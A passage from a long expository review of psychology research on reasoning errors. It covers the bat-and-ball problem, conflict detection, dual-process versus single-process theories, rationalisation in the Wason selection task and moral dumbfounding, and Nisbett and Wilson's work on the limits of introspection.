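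Kosourikhina and Handley suggest that people use a short cut, accepting these arguments because the conclusion repeats the terms of the premises in a matching form. People may instead read "if" as "if and only if", which would make the arguments valid and their intuition logical. The researchers doubt that this is the main explanation, because people accept such arguments less often when they can easily think of counterexamples.

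The same problem may affect other tests of conflict detection. Kosourikhina and Handley note that invalid arguments of this kind often make up half of the problems in studies of logic. They also cite a 2016 study of questions like the one about Linda, in which Balazs Aczel, Aba Szollosi and Bence Bago argued that people are less confident on the conflict versions partly because the options are closer in probability. The experiments with arguments don't show that doubts about the bat and ball have a similar source. But they do show that a drop in confidence doesn't prove that a person senses the correct answer, because it shows only that two impressions disagree, and both may be wrong.

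### Why people who are wrong think they did well

Even when people have some doubt about a wrong answer, they can greatly overrate how well they did. In *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) gave Frederick's three problems to 86 students at Indiana University and asked them how they and the other students had done.

The 29 students who gave the tempting answer to all three problems scored zero, but believed on average that they had solved 2.3 and that most others had solved 2.4. They estimated that about three-quarters of students had solved all three, when the true figure was 19%. The 14 students who did solve all three estimated their own score at 2.9 and most others' at 1.6, so they also overestimated the others, but by less.

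Mata and colleagues explain this by what each group knew. When asked what most other people had answered, nearly all of the students who had scored zero named their own answers. Most of those who had solved every problem also named the tempting answers, rather than their own. They knew two answers to each problem and could see why one would mislead people, while the students who had scored zero knew only one, which seemed so obvious that they assumed everyone had found it.

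The students who solved the problems may have been more confident because they were better at arithmetic. To check this, the researchers gave the same problems to 75 students in Lisbon and looked at those who solved some and missed others. On a scale from 1 to 9, these students were more confident in their correct answers (8.3) than in their tempting wrong ones (7.1). A general difference between confident and unconfident people therefore cannot explain this gap. But students may have solved the problems they found easier and been more confident about them for that reason.

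A third study, with 46 students, found little sign of doubt. It used two sets of four problems like the one about the boxers. The description suggested the wrong answer in one set and the right answer in the other. The 26 students who followed the description in every problem were about as confident after the misleading set (6.5) as after the other (6.7), and thought they had done equally well on both. With so few students and only one confidence rating per set, the study could easily have missed a small drop in confidence.

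People can be overconfident in this way and still have some doubt about particular answers. A person who is 72% confident instead of 90% still thinks she is right. She also can't work out the other answer from her doubt alone, so she has no reason to think that other people may have found it.

### What happens when people are told

Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tried many ways to get people to notice the error in the bat-and-ball problem. Their paper, *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants. An economist's summary, *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), gives many of the main figures.

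In five of the studies, with 3,219 people, some participants saw a warning. In one case, the words "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 23%. Across the various warnings, the change in that share ranged from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 17. *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, reports how long people took. In one sample, people took 21 seconds without a warning and 37 with one, and the share who were right rose from 43% to 52%. In another, they took 22 seconds without a warning and 33 with one, and the share who were right fell from 34% to 25%. The warnings made people spend more time on the problem, but the extra time did little to help them find the mistake.

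In eight experiments with 7,766 people, Meyer and Frederick told participants that 10 cents is not the answer, so they did not have to notice the error themselves. This raised the share of correct answers by 16 to 23 percentage points, but many people still failed. The paper sorts people into three groups by how they respond, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023). The "reflective" solve the problem without help. The "careless" say 10 cents but change it to 5 when they learn that 10 is wrong. The "hopeless" are unable or unwilling to find the answer even then.

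The careless are good evidence that people let through errors they could have corrected, because they solved the problem once they knew that their first answer was wrong. In the three experiments that gave the hint after a first answer, they made up 16 to 22% of all participants. The hopeless still failed after being told of their mistake, so not noticing it cannot be the whole explanation for their errors.

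The researchers also asked 2,002 people to consider, before answering, whether the correct answer could be 5. This more than doubled the share who answered correctly, but only to 31%. Another 1,001 people read the problem, then the sentence "The answer is $5", and then an instruction to enter the number 5 in the blank. Of these, 77% did so, and the rest got it wrong.

The 23% may have been paying attention. The participants in these two studies came from Google's consumer surveys, which people often have to complete before they can see a web page, and several commenters in *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* argued that such people answer as fast as they can. A commenter writing as one of the paper's authors replied that 80% of the wrong answers were 10. To get 10, a person has to find two numbers in the text and subtract one from the other, which is more work than copying the 5. Other commenters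 suggested that people suspected a trick, since tests don't normally give away the answer. They may then have worked out the price for themselves and made the usual mistake.

The reply rules out random typing, but someone who has seen many such questions might still skip the last two lines in haste and do the subtraction from habit. A writer at the economics blog Marginal Revolution would have liked to see the experiment repeated with payment for correct answers, but doubts that the lack of payment explains the result. Payment seems to help a little with the ordinary problem. The commenter writing as an author cites a study in which Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi a month's salary, and the share of correct answers rose by 13 percentage points.

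Inattention among survey-takers also can't explain errors that people will bet on. In another of Meyer and Frederick's studies, 22 Yale undergraduates made the usual mistake and then chose between a guaranteed dollar and two dollars if their answer was right. Sixteen chose the two dollars. That choice makes sense only for someone who thinks she is more likely right than wrong, so any doubts these sixteen had were too weak to stop them from betting.

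People easily see the error when the numbers are not their own. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from Meyer's university, describes an experiment with two groups. The researchers told the first group that a bat costs $100 and a ball costs $10, then asked whether the prices differ by $100. Hardly anyone thought they did. The second group worked out the prices from the usual problem, and most got the same two numbers. When the researchers asked them whether the prices differ by $100, three-quarters said they did. They could presumably subtract 10 from 100 as well as the first group could, but producing the answer themselves seems to have stopped them from seeing that it was wrong.

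Meyer and Frederick propose that people do check their answers, but only roughly. In the $110 version of the problem, the tempting prices are $100 and $10. They add up to the right total and differ by $90, which is close to the required $100. In general, if the total is T and the required difference is D, subtraction gives T − D for the ball and leaves D for the bat. Their difference, 2D − T, is too small by T − D, which is the tempting price of the ball. So when that price is low, the error is small and a rough check will miss it.

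If the bat instead cost only $20 more than the ball, subtraction would give $90 for the ball and $20 for the bat. That makes the bat cheaper than the ball, which even a careless person may notice is wrong. (The correct prices are $45 for the ball and $65 for the bat.) Meyer and Frederick found that as they reduced the price difference, people slowed down and the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 57%. On this view, people often sense that an answer is wrong when the error is large, but not when it is small.

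Meyer and Frederick also doubt that most people who solve the problem do so by intuition. Meyer notes in the article from CUHK Business School that time pressure greatly reduces the share of correct answers. He also objects that participants in the earlier research answered several modified versions of the problem and gave many of their quick correct answers in later rounds. By then they may have worked out the method slowly and be applying it quickly, rather than having the right intuition about a new problem.

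Nick Byrd notes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that both sides accept that some people answer correctly without reflecting, but disagree about how many do so and how. Byrd, a cognitive scientist, has asked people to think aloud while they solve such problems. The share of correct answers reached without apparent reflection ranged from about 20% to about 80%, with the higher figures for the bat and ball problem. But people may not mention every step when they think aloud, so this method could overstate how often they solve the problem without reflecting.

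### One system or two?

Many of these findings are hard to reconcile with the assumption that fast thinking produces the error and only slow thinking can produce the correct answer. De Neys calls this assumption exclusivity and argues that it conflicts with the evidence and creates a logical problem.

Theories of fast and slow thinking have to explain how people know when to start thinking slowly. The usual account is that they do so when their quick answer conflicts with what slow thinking would tell them. But they can discover the conflict only if they have already done the slow thinking. Kahneman suggested that slow thinking runs all the time at low effort, and that people put in more effort when it detects a problem. De Neys replies that if low effort is enough to find the correct answer, the answer doesn't require hard thinking, and if it isn't enough, the low-effort check has no correct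 answer to compare the quick one with.

Some theorists have added a third system to detect the conflict, but it too would have to wait for slow thinking to produce an answer. In Sloman's theory, both kinds of thinking run from the start, so no switch is needed. De Neys objects that people would then waste effort on easy questions and have to wait for slow thinking to finish before they could trust any quick answer. The only consistent way to keep exclusivity is to say that people never switch to slow thinking without an outside prompt. That would explain why some people answer 10 cents, but not why others correct themselves without help.

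The rough check that Meyer and Frederick describe may answer De Neys's objection to low-effort checking. That objection holds only if a check needs the correct answer for comparison, and not every check does. Someone who sees that the bat can't cost less than the ball can reject an answer that makes the bat cheaper before she has any idea what the right answer is.

De Neys's own solution is that fast thinking can produce several answers at once, including the correct one if a person has practised the relevant rule often enough. For example, a person might win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray has 100, nine of them red. The nine red marbles make the large tray attractive, but someone used to fractions may also feel drawn to the small one, which gives a 10% chance of winning instead of 9%.

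He represents a person's uncertainty as U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|, where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1. If the intuition for the large tray has a strength of 0.9 and the one for the small tray 0.2, uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the intuition for the small tray has a strength of 0.7 instead, uncertainty is 0.8. Slow thinking begins when uncertainty passes a threshold, and it ends when one intuition has become strong enough, or the other weak enough, to bring uncertainty back down. If the threshold were 0.5, a person with an uncertainty of 0.3 would choose the large tray with slight doubt and no further thought, while a person with an uncertainty of 0.8 would stop to think.

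This would explain why people can doubt a wrong answer and still give it. It also fits the finding that people have less doubt about the trick questions that fool almost everyone, since the correct intuition is presumably weak on those questions. But nobody can observe the strength of an intuition directly. If researchers infer it from the answers and confidence ratings that the model is supposed to explain, the model can fit almost any result. The formula also doesn't require either of the competing intuitions to be logical, and after Kosourikhina and Handley's experiments, there is no reason to assume that either is.

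De Neys says that his criticism applies whether people have two kinds of thinking or one. David Melnikoff and John Bargh attacked the division itself in their 2018 paper "The Mythical Number Two". Descriptions of the two systems usually combine several contrasts, such as conscious and unconscious, intentional and unintentional, and effortful and effortless. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that the features on each side don't always occur together. Similarly, cars can be petrol or electric, and manual or automatic, but that doesn't mean that all petrol cars are manual and all electric cars are automatic.

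The tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents, comes quickly and easily, as a System 1 answer should. But Byrd notes that, according to Meyer and Frederick, people often know they got it by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. In that respect, it looks more like slow thinking.

Evans and Stanovich had already answered this kind of objection in 2013. They agreed that the features don't always occur together, and said that most are only typical of one type of thinking or the other. They define slow thinking only by working memory and hypothetical thought, so a conscious but effortless subtraction doesn't contradict their theory. But with this narrower definition, we can't conclude that a thought is unconscious, outside the person's control or more likely to be wrong just because it makes little use of working memory.

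Evans and Stanovich also distinguished between types and styles of thinking. Slow thinking can be more or less careful, but they held that these differences of degree don't remove the difference in kind between thinking that relies on working memory and thinking that doesn't. As evidence, they cited experiments in which a memory task or a time limit makes errors more common, and studies of brain activity and of differences in ability.

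A single-process theory can explain much of the same evidence. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, often the same ones. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch proposed a more detailed model in 2008, in which a person's information about a choice forms a network of pieces that support or conflict with each other. An automatic process settles the network into the most coherent interpretation. Deliberate steps, such as looking for more information, change the network, but the same automatic process still produces the choice. Forst and Glöckner (2026) also defend a single-process account.

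In such a model, conflicting information makes the network take longer to settle and leaves the winning option with a smaller lead, so the person is slower and less confident. Psychologists treat both as signs of conflict detection, but the model produces them without one system monitoring another. A memory task could also increase errors by keeping people from using a relevant fact. So neither the drop in confidence nor the effect of the memory task shows that there are two kinds of thinking.

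Most of the findings about noticing errors therefore don't depend on how this dispute ends. The experiments compared early answers with later ones, and people who got a hint with people who didn't. Whatever produced the answers, people kept about four in five of their first mistakes on the Moses questions. Between 16 and 22% of those who tried the bat-and-ball problem corrected their answer only after the researchers told them that 10 was wrong.

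How we explain these failures depends on whether people have two systems of thinking or one. If there are two, "slow thinking let the answer through" means that a different kind of thinking could have found the mistake but was not used. If there is only one, the person who says the ball costs 10 cents stopped before she had taken in the words "more than the ball", and calling her System 2 lazy adds nothing to that explanation.

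## Does slow thinking check the quick answer or defend it?

Most people who give a wrong first answer keep it when they have time to think again. Some may not use the time. Others may use it to find reasons for the answer they already have, in which case telling them to think harder would only give them better arguments for the same mistake. Kahneman thought people do both. He usually described slow thinking as lazy, but in his 2011 book he added that, on matters of attitude, it is more of an apologist for fast thinking than a critic.

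### Reasons for choosing a card

The idea that slow thinking mainly supplies reasons comes from research on a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. People see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to pick the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

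The right cards are A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 would break the rule. The A card might not have a 3 on its back, and the 7 card might have an A. The 3 card can't break the rule, because the rule doesn't say that only A cards have a 3. But most people choose either A alone or A and 3, according to Evans in *Deductive Reasoning*.

Wason first thought that people were trying to prove the rule true when they should have been trying to prove it false. This matched the reasons people gave. They said they would turn over the A to look for a 3, and the 3 to look for an A, because finding the pair would make the rule true.

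Evans showed that this explanation can't be right by adding the word "not" to the rule: if a card has an A on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other. Most people still choose A and 3, which is now correct because a card with both would break the rule. If they had been trying to prove the rule true, they would have chosen A and 7. They seem to pick whichever cards the rule mentions, a tendency Evans calls matching bias.

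In 1975 Wason and Evans gave the same people both rules and asked them to explain their choices. *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task* (Lucas, 2007) reports that their explanations changed but their choices did not.

| Rule | Correct cards | Usual choice | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A and 7 | A alone, or A and 3 | It could prove the rule true |
| If A, then not 3 | A and 3 | A and 3 | It could prove the rule false |

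If these people had chosen cards by asking what could prove a rule false, they would have turned over the 7 when testing the first rule. Their choices for the second rule therefore don't show that they knew how to test a rule. Wason and Evans concluded that people chose the cards through an unconscious process, and that their conscious reasoning only justified the choice afterwards.

Evans and Wason (1976) then gave people a solution instead of letting them choose one. They told different groups that different solutions were correct, and asked each person to justify the one they were given. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution it was, and were generally very confident that their reasons were right.

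This experiment shows how easily people can produce reasons for a wrong answer and believe them. It is weaker evidence about people who choose their own cards, because the participants had good grounds for trusting the experimenters, much as a student who looks up an answer in the back of a textbook has good grounds for trying to work out why it is right.

Later researchers looked for signs of rationalisation while people were still choosing. If people pick a card immediately and then spend their time justifying it, they should look longer at the cards they pick than at those they reject. Evans found this in 1996 by asking people to point a computer mouse at whichever card they were considering. Maxwell Roberts objected that the method could have produced the result, so Lucas tracked people's eyes instead, in experiments with about 30 people each. They still looked longer at the cards they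 picked, though the difference was always small. When people thought aloud, they also said more about both sides of the cards they picked.

But people would also look longer at a card if they were weighing it up before choosing it. Lucas thinks Evans's theory best explains her results as a whole, but she accepts that Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's rival theory explains what people said aloud. In that theory, people choose the cards they expect to be most informative. Evans now accepts that slow thinking partly influences which cards people choose.

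### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

If people accept poor reasons because the reasons are their own, they should be more critical of the same reasons from someone else. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if someone else had made them.

Researchers gave 237 Americans five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain every answer they chose. The researchers then showed them each problem again with a different answer and an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. People could change their own answer if the argument persuaded them.

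On one problem, the researchers presented each person's own answer and argument as a stranger's. They told people who had been wrong that they had given the right answer, and people who had been right that they had given the most common wrong one.

Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed the swap. Of the others, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than when it supported the right one (41%). As a result, the share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

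A second experiment, with 174 people, tested the effect of giving reasons. People gave a fast, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it, and could change their answer as they wrote. Their average score was 2.9 out of 5 both before and after writing. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when people were later shown one of their own arguments as if it were a stranger's, those who didn't notice rejected it 69% of the time if it supported a wrong answer and 43% of the time if it supported the right one.

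Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness. People could tell good arguments from bad ones at least some of the time, but did not do so while writing their own.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the study in Discover magazine, points out that the results leave out the half of participants who noticed the trick, and that these people had tended to do better on the problems. The results therefore describe weaker reasoners better than stronger ones. The remaining participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, which careless people would have no reason to do, though inattention might explain why they did not recognise their own words.

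The swap also presented people's own arguments as a stranger's and, at the same time, gave them a different answer to defend. So a woman who now keeps the right answer may have seen the flaw in her old argument, or she may be sticking to what she thinks she said. In the first experiment, 18 people gave up a right answer they had argued for and kept a wrong one they had never chosen. Loyalty to an answer alone can't explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. But those who had been wrong now had the right answer in front of them, and some may have recognised it without judging the argument.

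Trouche and colleagues allow for part of this. They think that what matters is whether people agree with the conclusion, and that people are uncritical of their own arguments because they always agree with the conclusions. They compare their results with those of a 1983 study by Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, which used arguments like these two:

- Nothing addictive is cheap, but some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.
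- No millionaire works hard, but some rich people work hard, so some millionaires are not rich.

The two arguments have the same form, and neither conclusion follows. But 71% of people accepted the argument about cigarettes, whose conclusion is believable, and only 10% accepted the one about millionaires. When the arguments were valid, 89% accepted believable conclusions and 56% accepted unbelievable ones. Validity therefore raised acceptance by 18 percentage points when the conclusion was believable and by 46 points when it was not.

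One interpretation is that people examine an argument carefully only when they dislike its conclusion. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that people reason equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, but are readier to call the argument valid when they do. Either way, people are more likely to accept a bad argument if it supports something they already believe.

### Moral judgements that outlast their reasons

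If reasons defend a judgement but do not produce it, people should keep the judgement even after they have lost the reasons. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy looked for this in interviews with about 30 students, which they described in an unpublished 2000 paper.

In their best-known story, Julie and her brother Mark are on holiday together in France and decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Most people said this was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of a child with birth defects, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. When they said Julie and Mark would be hurt, he reminded them that nobody was. Students often abandoned one reason after another and still thought it was wrong. Haidt reported that they ended up saying something like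 "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." He called this moral dumbfounding.

Haidt built a theory of moral judgement on such cases in his 2001 paper "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail". In his theory, a person who hears about an act feels approval or disapproval at once, and that feeling becomes her judgement. If someone asks why, she looks for reasons to support it, as a lawyer looks for arguments for a client. Her reasons may then affect other people, mainly by giving them new feelings about the case. Haidt allowed that people can reason their way to a judgement against their first feeling, or change their mind by imagining someone else's position. But he thought people seldom do this alone, and that most correction comes from talking to others.

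Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in 2015 that people who condemn Julie and Mark do have reasons. The interview relies on students accepting everything in the story. But when the researchers asked, many people did not believe that the sex would be harmless to the siblings. Others thought that breaking such a moral rule is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. When the researchers excluded everyone who held either view, hardly anyone was left who condemned the siblings without a reason.

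This is a serious objection to the interviews. A student who privately doubts that the siblings will be fine still has her reason after the interviewer tells her that they were, even though she is no longer allowed to use it. She might also think that they took a reckless risk and were lucky.

In 2017, Cillian McHugh and colleagues developed clearer ways to identify dumbfounded people, such as offering them the statement that the act is wrong but they can't think of a reason. In 2020 they replied to Royzman, arguing that when people agree with a reason that a researcher offers, this does not show that their judgement depends on it. This fits Evans and Wason's finding that participants gave reasons for answers that were not their own.

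McHugh's team therefore counted a reason only if people mentioned it without prompting and agreed with it later. In two further studies, they also checked whether people applied the reason consistently. For example, someone who condemns the siblings because they might come to harm should presumably also object to a contact sport that might harm its players. Few people passed all these tests for the harm reason, and under the stricter rules the researchers again found people who were dumbfounded.

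These rules may be too strict. People do not always mention all their reasons, and someone can consistently think that a sport is worth the risk and sex between siblings is not. Royzman's rules probably count some reasons that had no effect on the judgement, while McHugh's leave out some that did. Both sets of rules rely on what people say about their reasons, so neither can establish what caused the judgement.

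Unlike people who rationalise successfully, dumbfounded people admit that they have run out of reasons. They tried to defend their judgement with slow thinking, failed, and kept the judgement anyway. McHugh's team reported in 2023 that a simultaneous memory task can make people less likely to offer reasons, as one would expect if finding reasons takes slow thinking.

Asking people for reasons can also change their moral judgements. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but no more or less sensitive to consequences. This goes against the idea that people reason only to defend their quick answers, but it doesn't show that the new judgements were better.

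### Rationalising or overriding

In 2015, Gordon Pennycook, Jonathan Fugelsang and Derek Koehler published a three-stage model in which slow thinking can either defend the quick answer or correct it. First, a problem brings one or more quick answers to mind, and one usually arrives before the others. Second, the person may notice that the answers conflict. If she doesn't, she gives the first answer with little further thought. If she does, she moves to the third stage and starts to think slowly. She may then rationalise, which means looking for reasons to keep the first answer, or she may set that answer aside in favour of another.

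In the problem about the strong man, he is either one of five boxers or one of 995 technicians. Someone who thinks "boxer" and then notices the numbers could work out how many of the technicians are likely to be strong. But she could also keep her answer by telling herself that nobody would bother to mention a technician's strength. In both cases she has a doubt and thinks about it. On this model, doubt makes slow thinking more likely but does not determine whether that thinking checks the quick answer or defends it.

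The evidence for the rationalising route comes largely from response times. People who gave the answer that fitted the description took longer when the numbers supported the other answer than when they supported the same one. Pennycook and colleagues infer that these people noticed the conflict and used the extra time to justify their first answer. But response times cannot show what people were thinking. Some may have tried to work out the other answer and given up, and others may only have hesitated.

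A dislike of effort might explain why people don't check a quick answer, but not why they would make the effort to build a case for it. De Neys discussed this puzzle in a 2020 comment on Cushman's article about rationalisation, and concluded that rationalising must have some use of its own.

De Neys (2025), in *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, treats justification as one of four functions of slow thinking, along with response control, response generation and regulation. With the bat and ball, a person might hold back the answer "10 cents" (control), calculate that the ball costs 5 cents (generation) and then explain why 5 cents is right (justification). Even someone who thought of 5 cents at once may need justification, because they may not know how to defend the answer.

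Justification in this sense is broader than rationalisation, because the reasons can be good. In *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues tested whether slow thinking helps people find good reasons for correct answers. They ran three studies with a total of 300 people, using the bat-and-ball problem, problems like the one about the boxers, and choices between risky options. People answered some problems under time pressure and others without it, but they always had unlimited time to explain their answers. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it referred to the right logical principle.

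In two of the three tasks, people who had answered correctly were more likely to give a sound explanation if they had answered slowly. Beauvais and colleagues conclude that slow thinking helps people understand their own intuitions. But some of the quick correct answers may have been lucky guesses, with no sound intuition to explain, and some of the slow ones may have come from reasoning through the problem rather than from intuition. Either would produce the difference, even if slow thinking did nothing to make intuitions clearer.

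People can give a correct answer without knowing why it is correct. *Adieu Bias*, a study of training for French speakers, asked people how they had reached their final answers. It reports correct justifications for 105 of 170 correct answers in the trained group and 64 of 96 in the control group, or a little under two-thirds overall. Some of those who answered correctly without giving a correct justification may still have known the reason, since they could simply say that they had guessed or followed a gut feeling.

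### When more thinking corrects errors

Slow thinking might seem most likely to defend a first reaction when the subject is politics. Some psychologists think people use it to protect their own side's views, so a Democrat who thinks longer about a false story that flatters Democrats would find more reasons to believe it. Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested this in 2020 by asking 1,635 people to judge whether true and false news headlines were accurate.

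People judged each headline twice, using the two-response method, with a time limit and a memory task for the first judgement. A comparison group judged each headline only once, with as much time as they wanted. People believed the false headlines less in their second judgements than in their first, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed. The comparison group also believed fewer false headlines than the first group did in its rushed judgements, so the improvement did not come merely from seeing a headline twice. People favoured headlines that suited their own party about as much after thinking as before.

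This is good evidence that thinking longer can correct errors, even on a subject where people have a side to defend. But many false headlines are implausible to anyone who stops to compare them with what they know. People had also only just read these headlines, and had not argued for them or built other beliefs on them.

The same three researchers found a different pattern in a 2023 study of arguments about climate change. People who had more time to think judged the arguments more in line with their existing beliefs about the climate. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, more thinking did not increase the effect of political party. SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), a summary of a conference talk by other psychologists who planned to repeat the study, describes it as suggesting that elaborate reasoning increases motivated reasoning.

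Bago and colleagues do not accept that conclusion, because it can be reasonable to judge a new argument by what one already believes. A doctor who reads that a sugar pill cures cancer should trust her training over the article. But someone whose beliefs about the climate are wrong will also use them to judge new arguments, and the longer she thinks, the more firmly she may reject a good one. She could be defending a mistake without wanting to reach any particular conclusion.

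The fairest way to compare correction with defence is to look at how often people abandon wrong and right first answers. On the trick questions about Moses and similar errors, people given more time corrected 21% of their wrong first answers and abandoned only 6% of their right ones. They often missed the mistake, but they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. In the second experiment by Trouche and colleagues, people were only slightly more likely to change wrong answers (17%) than right ones (13%).

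The instructions may explain part of this difference. Trouche's participants had to write an argument for the answer they had just given, and Wason and Evans also asked people to explain their choices. People in the Moses experiments only had to answer again. Someone who has to justify an answer will look for points in its favour, so the first two studies may make slow thinking look more defensive than it is when nobody asks for reasons. The problems also differed. The Moses question relies on something people already know, and a person who notices the wrong name needs no further reasoning to reject it.

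In *Reflections on reflection*, Evans (2019) still holds that people mostly reason in support of their first intuition, though he accepts that they sometimes override it. The experiments support his view for logic problems that people have to explain, but not as a general rule, because people may keep a wrong answer without thinking any further, and so without defending it.

Slow thinking seems most likely to correct an answer when the person knows something that contradicts it and has a reason to look for it. People who read a false headline a second time may remember a fact that rules it out. The people Meyer and Frederick called "careless" could solve the bat-and-ball problem, and did so once they learned that 10 cents was wrong. Slow thinking is more likely to defend an answer when people already agree with it, have to account for it, and have no easy way to find out it is wrong. Anna,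 the manager who chose Tom because she liked him, is in that position when she writes her report on the interviews. Nothing in the file will show her that Priya would have been better. She might be more critical if a colleague had chosen Tom and she had to approve the colleague's reasons.

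## Do people know the real causes of their judgements?

Anna's report on the interviews will say that she chose Tom for his experience of audits, and she may believe it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argued that people cannot check such explanations by looking inward. In their view, people explain their own judgements much as a stranger would, by asking what would plausibly cause them, and then mistake this guess for something they have observed in their own minds.

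The argument has three premises. People often fail to mention things that influenced them. They also name things that had no effect on them. And people who only hear a description of a situation give much the same explanations as people who were in it. If Anna could observe the causes of her choice, she should explain it better than an outsider can.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about their own minds, including what they feel, what they are attending to and what they plan to do. They also accepted that people can often report steps on the way to an answer. They asked an acquaintance how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he knew exactly how, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He had reported a step, but he could not say how his uncle's name had come to him.

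### Influences that people miss

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known example by accident, while trying to test whether the smell of clothes affects how shoppers judge them. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the results from Wilson and Nisbett's 1978 paper.

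| Position of the stockings | Share who chose them |
|---|---|
| Far left | 12% |
| Centre left | 17% |
| Centre right | 31% |
| Far right | 40% |

When the researchers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, and many glanced at the interviewer as if they were dealing with a madman. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position had an effect, but they suggested that shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later items.

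In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Memorising that pair made them more likely to say Tide. Across eight such tasks, the memorised words raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the words, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some of the students were probably right, since about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway.

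An experiment on liking comes closer to Anna's situation. Students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke with a European accent. He was friendly and enthusiastic in one film, and cold and distrustful of his students in the other. Most who saw the friendly version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who had seen the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

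### Influences that had no effect

The same researchers gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. On average, the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the passage more moving. In another experiment, students watched a film while someone ran a power saw in the corridor. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

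Norman Maier had found both kinds of mistake in one experiment in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to hold both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then solved the problem within about 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint beforehand, by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

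Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in general. But they were bad at finding such situations, and their own theories about what causes judgements were no better than those of their participants. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many of those they expected to have no effect did influence people.

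They also admitted that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that others may have reported one because the researchers seemed to expect it. For example, someone who suspected that she picked the stockings because they were on the right might have said she chose them for the knit to avoid embarrassment.

### What outsiders would say

The third premise matters most, because people could make many mistakes about themselves and still know more than anyone else does. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006) describes the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. Researchers compare the reports of participants in an experiment with the predictions of people who have only read a general description of it. If the participants are consistently more accurate, they must have some private source of information.

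Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran this test with a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Women who read the file made four judgements about the applicant and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, said how such details would affect their judgements.

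| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and real effects | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader likes her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were right about what affected their judgement of her intelligence, but outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). Everyone knows that good grades are a sign of intelligence, so readers could report that her grades mattered without looking inward. On the other three judgements, readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects, and outsiders made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people. They proposed that psychologists treat a report as evidence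 of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

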